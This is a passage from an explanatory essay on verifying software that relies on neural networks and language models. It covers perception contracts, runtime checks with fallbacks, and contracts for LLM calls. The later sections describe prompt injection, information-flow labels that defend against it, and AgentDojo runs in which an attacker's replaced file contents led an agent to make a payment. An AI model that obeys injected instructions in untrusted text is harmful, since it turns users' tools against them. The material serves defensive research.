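and one of the two current errors cancels the previous one. The car stays within 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 of the centre. (On the second step it can reach 2.8, because the program starts with a previous reading of 0, which has no error.) The car is safe with this camera, so the weakest assumption allows it.

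Păsăreanu and colleagues applied their method to TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line of a taxiway. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees from it. They divided the distances and headings into three ranges each, which gave a 99-state model of the controller and aircraft. Their algorithm worked backwards from the failures to find which estimates must not occur at each point. The resulting assumption has only 7 states when it constrains the estimates alone. With 303 possible estimates instead of nine, it has 301 states and took 82 seconds to compute.

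Engineers can also extract simpler rules for single images. For example, suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres off the line and has turned outwards by more than about 12 degrees. The rule allows the network to report the right distance but a straight heading, because that error is harmless. It does not allow the network to report that the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight. An industrial partner uses these rules to work out what to require of the network.

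However, the assumption depends heavily on the model. A broken network that always outputs "on the line and pointing straight" satisfies it, because the modelled aircraft starts that way and nothing pushes it off course. In the cross-wind example, the same network would let the car drift off the road. Păsăreanu and colleagues also consider it infeasible to prove that a real camera and network satisfy the assumption. They propose using the assumption in tests, in training and as a check while the system runs.

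### Using a second network as the precondition

Cheng and colleagues ran a verifier on part of a large vision network from Audi. The network reads a camera image and returns the next point that a car should head for. They wanted to prove that its output would never steer the car far to the left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a formula over pixels, so the team used images labelled by people to train a small classifier that recognises right-hand bends. The classifier's inputs are the values in one of the Audi network's last layers.

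The verifier then needs to analyse only the classifier and the few layers after that point. It searches for values at that point that make the classifier answer "right-hand bend" and the Audi network steer far left. If none exist, no image can produce both outputs, so skipping the earlier layers is sound.

Allowing every possible value in that layer would make the analysis too imprecise, so Cheng and colleagues restricted each neuron to the range it covered on the training images. The car must raise a warning whenever a neuron leaves its range. Ranges alone were often still too loose, for the same reason that they failed on the cross-wind car, so in some cases the team also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons.

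With these restrictions, they proved that the network never steers far left in a right-hand bend. They couldn't prove that it never goes straight on in such a bend, and they suspect that this reflects a real limitation of the network. The method also failed for preconditions about traffic in the next lane because the classifier did hardly better than chance, probably because the network's last layers no longer contain information that it doesn't need for steering.

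The proof doesn't apply to bends that the classifier misses. Cheng and colleagues account for this by giving the guarantee a probability of 1 − γ, where γ is the share of all images in which the classifier misses a right-hand bend. If few images show a right-hand bend, 1 − γ can be close to 100% even when the classifier misses half of them, as with Bastani's network for detecting people.

### Giving each reading a probability

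A perception contract treats all permitted readings alike, so one rare bad reading can make M(x) too large for a proof. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use probabilities instead. They divide the possible states into tiles, count how often each reading occurs in each tile, and calculate a confidence interval for its probability. A model checker, a program that analyses all possible runs of a model, then finds the lowest probability of success consistent with the intervals. The result has the form "with 95% confidence in the data, a run succeeds with probability at least 69%".

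They also consider moving the system to a new environment, which they say earlier work on perception contracts had not investigated. They collect readings there and use Bayesian statistics to calculate the probability that the new environment's true frequencies lie within the old intervals. If that probability is high, the old guarantee probably still applies.

In their first experiment, a simulated vehicle travels to a target whose position it can only estimate. The 69% above is the guarantee from its usual starting point, although every run succeeded in four sets of simulations. For those sets, the method gave a probability of between 65% and 78% that the old intervals still applied. In ten changed environments, where the success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, it gave 0% every time. This was an easy test, though, because the researchers left out milder changes that they couldn't classify.

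The percentages are medians over the tiles, so a result of 70% means that at least half of the tiles scored 70% or more. The rest may have scored lower, and the vehicle may have to cross them. The model also draws a new random disturbance at every step, whereas real fog tends to last, and an error in judging the road from one camera picture is likely to recur in the next. Scale is another problem. A second experiment, with a camera and a car in a valley, needed 1,008 tiles for just two variables. The paper's 99.9% guarantees are for a car that is already moving fast and close to its goal.

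### Does this only move the uncertainty?

A sceptic could say that perception contracts solve nothing, because the proof that the car will stay on the road assumes that every reading lies in M(x), and no number of samples can establish that. The samples also cover only the conditions that somebody thought of. The published landing analysis varies the ambient light and the sun, so its contract gives no assurance about a dirty lens.

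Astorga and colleagues accept that nobody can prove conformance, but reply that it is at least easy to test. A single picture from a known position can show that the network violates its contract, without risking a crash. For the cross-wind car, a reading that is off by 0.3 violates the contract, but in a test drive it would take the car off the road only if the wind and the steering were also close to their worst. A contract can also reveal errors that happen to be harmless during a test. In one of Astorga and colleagues' images, LaneNet mistakes a three-lane road for a two-lane one. This error breaks the invariant only at higher speeds, but the estimate violates the contract whatever the car's speed during the test.

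The reply is convincing for finding faults. Miao and colleagues traced all 12 of their failures to violations of conformance, and most of the lighting conditions that Li and colleagues tried from the excluded set did cause bad landings. The reply is less convincing for showing that a system is safe, because the networks fail the test. All of these experiments with perception contracts took place in simulators, where pictures from known positions are very easy to produce, and even there between 1% and 28% of readings violated the contract. Applying the safety theorem to a whole landing would require either a larger M, for which the boxes may not leave enough room, or a theorem that tolerates an occasional reading outside M.

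## What can be proved when the program checks the network's answer itself?

A wrong answer from a network does no harm if the program detects it and replaces it before acting on it. For the car in the cross-wind, detecting it takes one line of code and replacing it takes another:

```
v = c(reading, previous)
if not (-1.25 < v + 2*reading - previous < 1.25):
    v = previous - 2*reading
velocity = velocity + v
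```

The program calls the network as before, then computes the bracket from the two readings and the network's answer. If the bracket exceeds the limit in the car's contract, the program discards the answer and uses conventional code, called the fallback, to compute y − 2x instead. This value makes the bracket 0.

### Why the proof works for any network

Let f be the network, h the fallback, P the contract's precondition and Q its postcondition. The combined call is

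g(x) = f(x) if Q(x, f(x)) is true, and h(x) otherwise

Suppose somebody has proved that the fallback keeps the contract, so Q(x, h(x)) holds for every x that satisfies P. For any such x, if the network's answer passes the test, then g(x) = f(x), and Q holds because the program has just checked it. If the answer fails, then g(x) = h(x), and Q holds by the proof about the fallback. So g keeps the contract in both cases. The argument assumes nothing about f except that the call returns and leaves the program's other variables unchanged, so the proof can havoc the call.

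Daggitt and colleagues' system theorem applies to every function that satisfies the car's contract, including g. The car therefore never leaves the road, whether the network is well trained, filled with random numbers or supplied by an attacker. The proof doesn't require Marabou to verify the network, and it still holds if the network is retrained.

The check also removes several of the car's earlier problems. In the run that reached the unverified corner, the network returned 0 for two readings of 2.64. With the check, the program computes a bracket of 2.64 and uses the fallback's −2.64 instead, so the car's next position is 0.40 rather than 3.04. The program that divided its readings by the wrong number got an answer of 3 for two readings of 0.5. That makes the bracket 3.5, so the program uses the fallback there too. The check uses the readings in metres and the final answer, so it catches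 any violation caused by scaling, rounding or quantisation inside the call.

When the program checks the network's answers, the network's failure rate is still a poor argument for safety, but it is a good measure of how often the program can use those answers. If the network violates its contract in 1% of the 36 million calls made in 1,000 hours, the program uses the fallback 360,000 times, and the car still never leaves the road.

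The fallback in this example is so good that the network seems pointless. Usually the fallback is crude, and the network is better at something the contract doesn't mention, such as saving fuel. Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller without any guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. Engineers first used it to try out complicated new controllers on safety-critical systems. The safe controller only has to be simple enough to verify and able to keep the system safe or make it safe again. As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, it doesn't have to match the high-performance controller's abilities.

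### When a check is possible

The program must be able to compute the postcondition from values it has when the call returns. The car's test meets this condition because it needs only two readings and the network's answer. The program can't check a perception contract this way, because testing whether a reading is within 0.25 metres of the true position requires the true position, which the program doesn't have. A second sensor helps only a little. If both sensors should be accurate to within 0.25 metres and their readings differ by more than 0.5 metres, at least one is wrong, but two sensors that agree may both be wrong.

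The check itself must be correct and fast enough. If the network returns "not a number", the car's test above rejects the answer. A test written the other way round, using the fallback if the bracket is at least 1.25 or at most −1.25, would accept it, because both comparisons would be false. The test also involves some rounding, which a slightly stricter limit, such as 1.249, can allow for. The program also needs a timer that triggers the fallback if the network never returns an answer.

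Some systems use a second network to judge whether an action is safe, but that network then needs verifying too. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that correctness is not guaranteed if the second network is unverified.

Finally, a safe fallback must exist whenever the program needs one, which can complicate the check. In the grid program, testing x < 10 isn't enough, because a vehicle at x = 9 with a speed of 2 passes the test but can no longer brake in time.

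Suppose the network's choice gives the vehicle a new speed v of 0 or more towards the wall. The vehicle first moves v cells. If it then brakes as hard as it can, it moves another v − 1, v − 2 and so on down to 1, which adds up to v(v − 1)/2. The program should therefore accept the choice only if

x + v + v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 9

At x = 7, keeping a speed of 2 gives 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, so the program rejects that choice. Slowing to 1 gives 8, which passes. Any choice that passes leaves enough room to brake at the next step, so if the vehicle starts with enough room, the fallback is always available. Someone has to work out such a rule for each system.

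The antibiotic device's program can test the device's contract before each dose and fall back to giving no dose if the test fails. This makes the safety theorem true for any network. If the network's answers always fail the test, the device is still safe but never treats anyone, so its usefulness depends on the network.

### Checking the reply of a language model

Network verifiers can't currently prove useful contracts for large language models, so a program that needs an exact postcondition has to test the model's reply. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a program that asks a model to find the postcode in an address and add the missing space. Ordinary code could test whether the reply has the format of a British postcode and whether the same characters occur in the address. If the address contains only one string of that form, only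 one reply can pass. If it contains two, a reply could pass and still be wrong.

The fallback can be a conventional search, a refusal or a question to a person. The program can call the model again first, but it needs a limit on the number of attempts and a fallback after the last one.

Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, studied 496 LLM call sites in 40 popular open-source agents totalling 13.4 million lines of code. An LLM call site is a place where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. One reply may contain several outputs, such as a report and a choice of tool, so they split the replies into 917 separate outputs. Of these outputs, 48% can determine which code runs next or can themselves run as code, and 73% of that group never reach a person.

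Weng and colleagues treat each call to the network as a contract with conditions before the call, in the prompt and after the reply. They found 5,017 constraints in the programs they studied and sorted them into three levels of assurance.

| Level | How the program imposes the constraint | What can break it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | It asks the model to comply | A mistake by the model, or an instruction hidden in its input | 21.9% |
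| Code-checked | It tests the value and rejects or repairs a bad one | A bug in the check | 70.5% |
| Capability-bound | It never gives the model the means to violate the constraint | Nothing, if the boundary itself is sound | 7.6% |

The prompt-only constraints include 268 that ordinary code could have tested, such as a maximum list length or a fixed set of permitted names.

These figures are less reassuring when compared with the constraints the programs should have had. Of the 2,699 constraints that Weng and colleagues expected, 63% were not fully met. In most of these cases the program tested the property, but only for some values or on some paths. Postconditions were the worst category, with 72% not fully met. Although 82% of call sites had code checks both before and after the call, only 5.3% satisfied their whole expected contract.

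Programs often check the form of a reply rather than its meaning. One program asks a model whether a topic is suitable and tells it to answer "Yes." or "No.", but rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a refusal to answer counts as approval. Another program asks a model whether an action complies with a policy, and allows the action if the reply is empty or the request fails. Both programs fall back to the dangerous choice. The construction used for the car would guarantee nothing here, because nobody could prove that this fallback keeps the contract.

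In run-time tests, some of the gaps led to real failures. In every such case, small code changes that enforced the missing constraints stopped the original failure.

### Deriving a contract without seeing the code

A missing check leaves no trace in a program, so reading the code isn't enough to find it. Weng and colleagues needed a description of what each call should guarantee that didn't depend on what the programmers had written. They divided the work between four AI agents, all running on the model GPT-5.6 Sol:

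1. One agent read the code and described the call's purpose in general terms. The description had to remain true if somebody replaced the prompt, the parser, the checks and the fallback.
2. Another agent received only this description and wrote the expected contract.
3. Another received only the code and listed the constraints that it enforced.
4. The last agent compared the two contracts.

The expected contract could include a constraint only if a concrete failure could happen without it, it rejected no legitimate reply, and the other constraints didn't already imply it. Three of the researchers reviewed the results, making 17,428 judgements. They checked the descriptions and expected contracts without access to the code.

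This is a sensible way to find omissions, but it doesn't produce a uniquely correct contract. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might include different constraints. The first agent's description could also carry over some of the programmers' choices. Reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for this, and excluding them changed the 63% figure by less than one percentage point. The same model wrote both the descriptions and the contracts, so it could have missed the same things in both, which is harder to rule out.

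The reviewers' agreement is also less informative than it seems. When they judged whether the descriptions were independent of the code, one standard measure of agreement was 0.92 and another was 0.33. Weng and colleagues explain that the lower measure can be misleading when nearly all the answers are the same. This effect is well known, but it also means that the reviewers rarely disagreed because few cases seemed doubtful to them.

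The 5.3% mostly follows from the 63%, because a typical contract has four constraints. If each one held independently with a probability of 37%, all four would hold only about 2% of the time. Many of the gaps are also harmless for security. Weng and colleagues reviewed them by hand and excluded 83% from their list of exploitable ones, for example because a later check would stop the bad value.

### Guarantees that hold for any reply

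Some properties of a program hold whatever the model replies. The simplest are about types. *λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines a small language for programs that call language models. The language has functions, tools, loops and guards, which test a value against a condition. A call to a model has the type Str → Str, meaning it takes text and returns text. Liu proves that a well-typed program either produces a value of the right type or stops at a failed guard. The proof assumes that every tool returns a result, and it covers only models at temperature 0, where a model should always give the same reply to the same request.

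This theorem holds even if the model replies with nonsense, because it only requires the reply to be text. The type plays the same role as the contract 0 ≤ a ≤ 8 in the grid program. A guard adds a stronger postcondition, but it stops the program when the reply doesn't satisfy it. The program also needs a fallback if it is to continue and still meet the contract.

Liu also proves that a loop with a limit of n finishes if every call inside it does. This is useful for agents, which often call a model repeatedly until its output indicates that the task is complete. The published proof gives a maximum of n passes, but it assumes that each pass calls the loop again at most once, as in an ordinary agent. The language also permits a pass that calls the loop twice. Such a program would still finish, but it could need 2ⁿ − 1 passes, which is over a million for n = 20, so a cost estimate based on 20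 passes could be far too low.

Liu turned the theory into a tool that looks for mistakes in agents' configuration files, such as a loop with no way to stop. The tool reported errors in 94.1% of 835 files from GitHub. Liu checked 50 of the reported errors by hand and found that 23 were false alarms, because the part reported missing was in Python code or other settings outside the file. An extended version that also read the Python code recognised 22 of these 23 false alarms. Even a property that holds for any reply can be hard to establish if the analysis covers only part of the program.

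Permissions give stronger guarantees than types. In *LACUNA* (2026), a model writes code to fill a gap in a program, and that code can use only the capabilities available at that point, such as a particular file or network connection. If no network connection is available there, the code can't use one, whatever the model writes. The compiler has to block ways around this rule. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) therefore compiles agents' code in a restricted version of the language Scala that omits features that could hide which capabilities the code uses.

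Weng and colleagues call this the capability-bound level. They found that only 25% of the constraints that needed such a boundary had one. Programmers more often relied on a check in the code.

### Following untrusted text through a program

Permissions are too coarse for some tasks. A banking assistant may need to read web pages and send money, but the content of a web page shouldn't determine who receives the money. That could happen through prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text that it should treat only as information.

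Garby, Gordon and Sands deal with this in a small language called LLMbda. Every value in it has a label that marks it as untrusted, secret, both or neither. Anything the program computes from an untrusted value is also untrusted. Conversations with a model have labels too, so once the program has sent a model untrusted text, the replies in that conversation are untrusted. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, the program tests the labels and stops if they are unacceptable. The program can keep untrusted text from affecting everything that follows by reading it in a separate conversation and then discarding that conversation.

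The main theorem compares two runs of a program that differ only in their untrusted inputs. If the program always finishes, every part of the result without the "untrusted" label has the same probability distribution in both runs. If the program sometimes fails to finish, the distributions can differ by at most the average of the two runs' probabilities of not finishing. If those probabilities are 2% and 4%, the difference is at most 3%.

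The theorem assumes nothing about the content of the replies. It even covers programs that run code written by the model, because the results of that code inherit the conversation's label. Garby and colleagues proved the theorem in Lean. Their proof includes the interpreter that runs LLMbda programs, which avoids a gap between the verified program and the one that runs, but it does not include the link to the model's server.

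A strict rule against untrusted data would make some ordinary requests impossible. If a user asks an assistant to pay the bill in a file, the payment details have to come from the file. LLMbda therefore lets a program endorse a value, which means relabelling it as trusted. The risk depends on how many possibilities the value can take. If a model sorts an email into one of eight categories and the program endorses only the category, the sender can influence at most three bits of trusted data. Endorsing a bank account number lets an attacker influence many more bits. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing untrusted data doesn't weaken the protection of secrets.

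One experiment tested an LLMbda agent on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs, which covered three models, 16 tasks and nine attacks, with three repetitions of each combination. For about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the agent's plan would never have included the action the attacker wanted, so the labels were hardly needed. The other 423 runs were a better test of the labels, and they included both successful attacks.

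In both of those runs, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the agent's plan endorsed the replaced contents. A label records where a bill came from, not whether the bill is genuine. Without endorsement, the agent blocked this attack as well, but it completed fewer tasks. With the model Qwen3.7-plus and no attacks, its success rate fell from 75% to 62.5%, although with only 16 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

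The guarantee also depends on the programmers. Somebody has to label every source correctly and put a test in front of every sensitive action.

### Properties that need a correct reply

Consider an assistant that reads an email, files it in one of five folders and sends its user a summary.

| Property | How the program ensures it | Holds for any reply? |
|---|---|---|
| The folder is one of the five | It tests the name and otherwise uses "Other" | Yes |
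| The assistant never deletes an email | It gives the model no way to delete anything | Yes |
| The email can't change who receives the summary | It takes the address only from trusted data | Yes |
| Every number in the summary occurs in the email | It tests each number and otherwise sends the email's first lines | Yes |
| The folder is the right one | It relies on the model | No |
| The summary is faithful | It relies on the model | No |

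The test on the numbers would catch an invented price, but not a summary that turns "we cannot accept £500" into "we accept £500". Nobody has a formula for whether a summary is faithful, just as nobody has one for whether a picture shows a road.

A program can fully check an answer only if an exact test for correctness exists, however hard the answer was to find. A theorem prover can check a proof that took a model days to find, because the rules for a correct proof are exact. No such test exists for a one-sentence summary, even though the model may take only a second to write it.

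Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, similarly distinguishes computational verification, which proves that an output meets a stated specification given the program's inputs, from semantic verification, which would prove that the output is correct about the world. Koomullil doesn't attempt the second. In his framework, a model's answers come with certificates that Lean can check, and each certificate lists its assumptions. Some are basic axioms of Lean, some are standard theorems that still need a formal proof, and some are cryptographic. The remaining five concern judgements by models or people, or how a model produced its samples, and mathematics can't remove them.

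One certificate concerns answers based on retrieved documents. A model splits the answer into separate claims, and another model rates how strongly the documents support or contradict each one. The program releases the answer only if enough of it is supported and the contradicted part is below a limit. Koomullil proves that this check works as specified, but the proof doesn't cover whether the ratings are accurate. If the second model overlooks a contradiction, the program can release a false claim with a valid certificate. In a test with deliberately inserted contradictions, the check caught all of them and wrongly blocked 6.4% of the other answers.

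Koomullil also proposes a fallback that is more useful than withholding everything. The program keeps the set of claims with the greatest total weight that satisfies all its rules. In an invented medical example, the documents contradict the claim that an allergy check found no problem. The program drops this claim, the drug recommendation that depends on it, and a follow-up schedule with too little support. It keeps the diagnosis and the dose frequency. The result satisfies every rule, but it includes a dose frequency without naming the drug, because nobody had written a rule that the dose depends on the drug.

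The same weakness appeared in an experiment with an agent that manages files. Koomullil's program tests a precondition before each action, such as whether a file belongs to the user or is old enough to delete. Koomullil inserted 18 unsafe actions into the agent's runs. The program blocked 12 of them, well short of the 95% target, while a simple list of forbidden patterns blocked five. The program blocked none of six legitimate actions that changed or deleted files. Of the six unsafe actions it missed, five were deletions within the permitted number, which broke none of the stated rules. The other moved a recent file, and the rule for moving files had no condition on age. The proofs were all correct, but the rules didn't cover everything that Koomullil considered unsafe.

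A program can also use another model to check whether a summary is faithful or an action is sensible. This may catch many mistakes, but both models may fail on the same cases. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) uses such checks on changes that AI agents propose to cloud infrastructure. Its gate enforces the approval procedure for every change, but provides only probabilistic assurance that an approved change makes sense.
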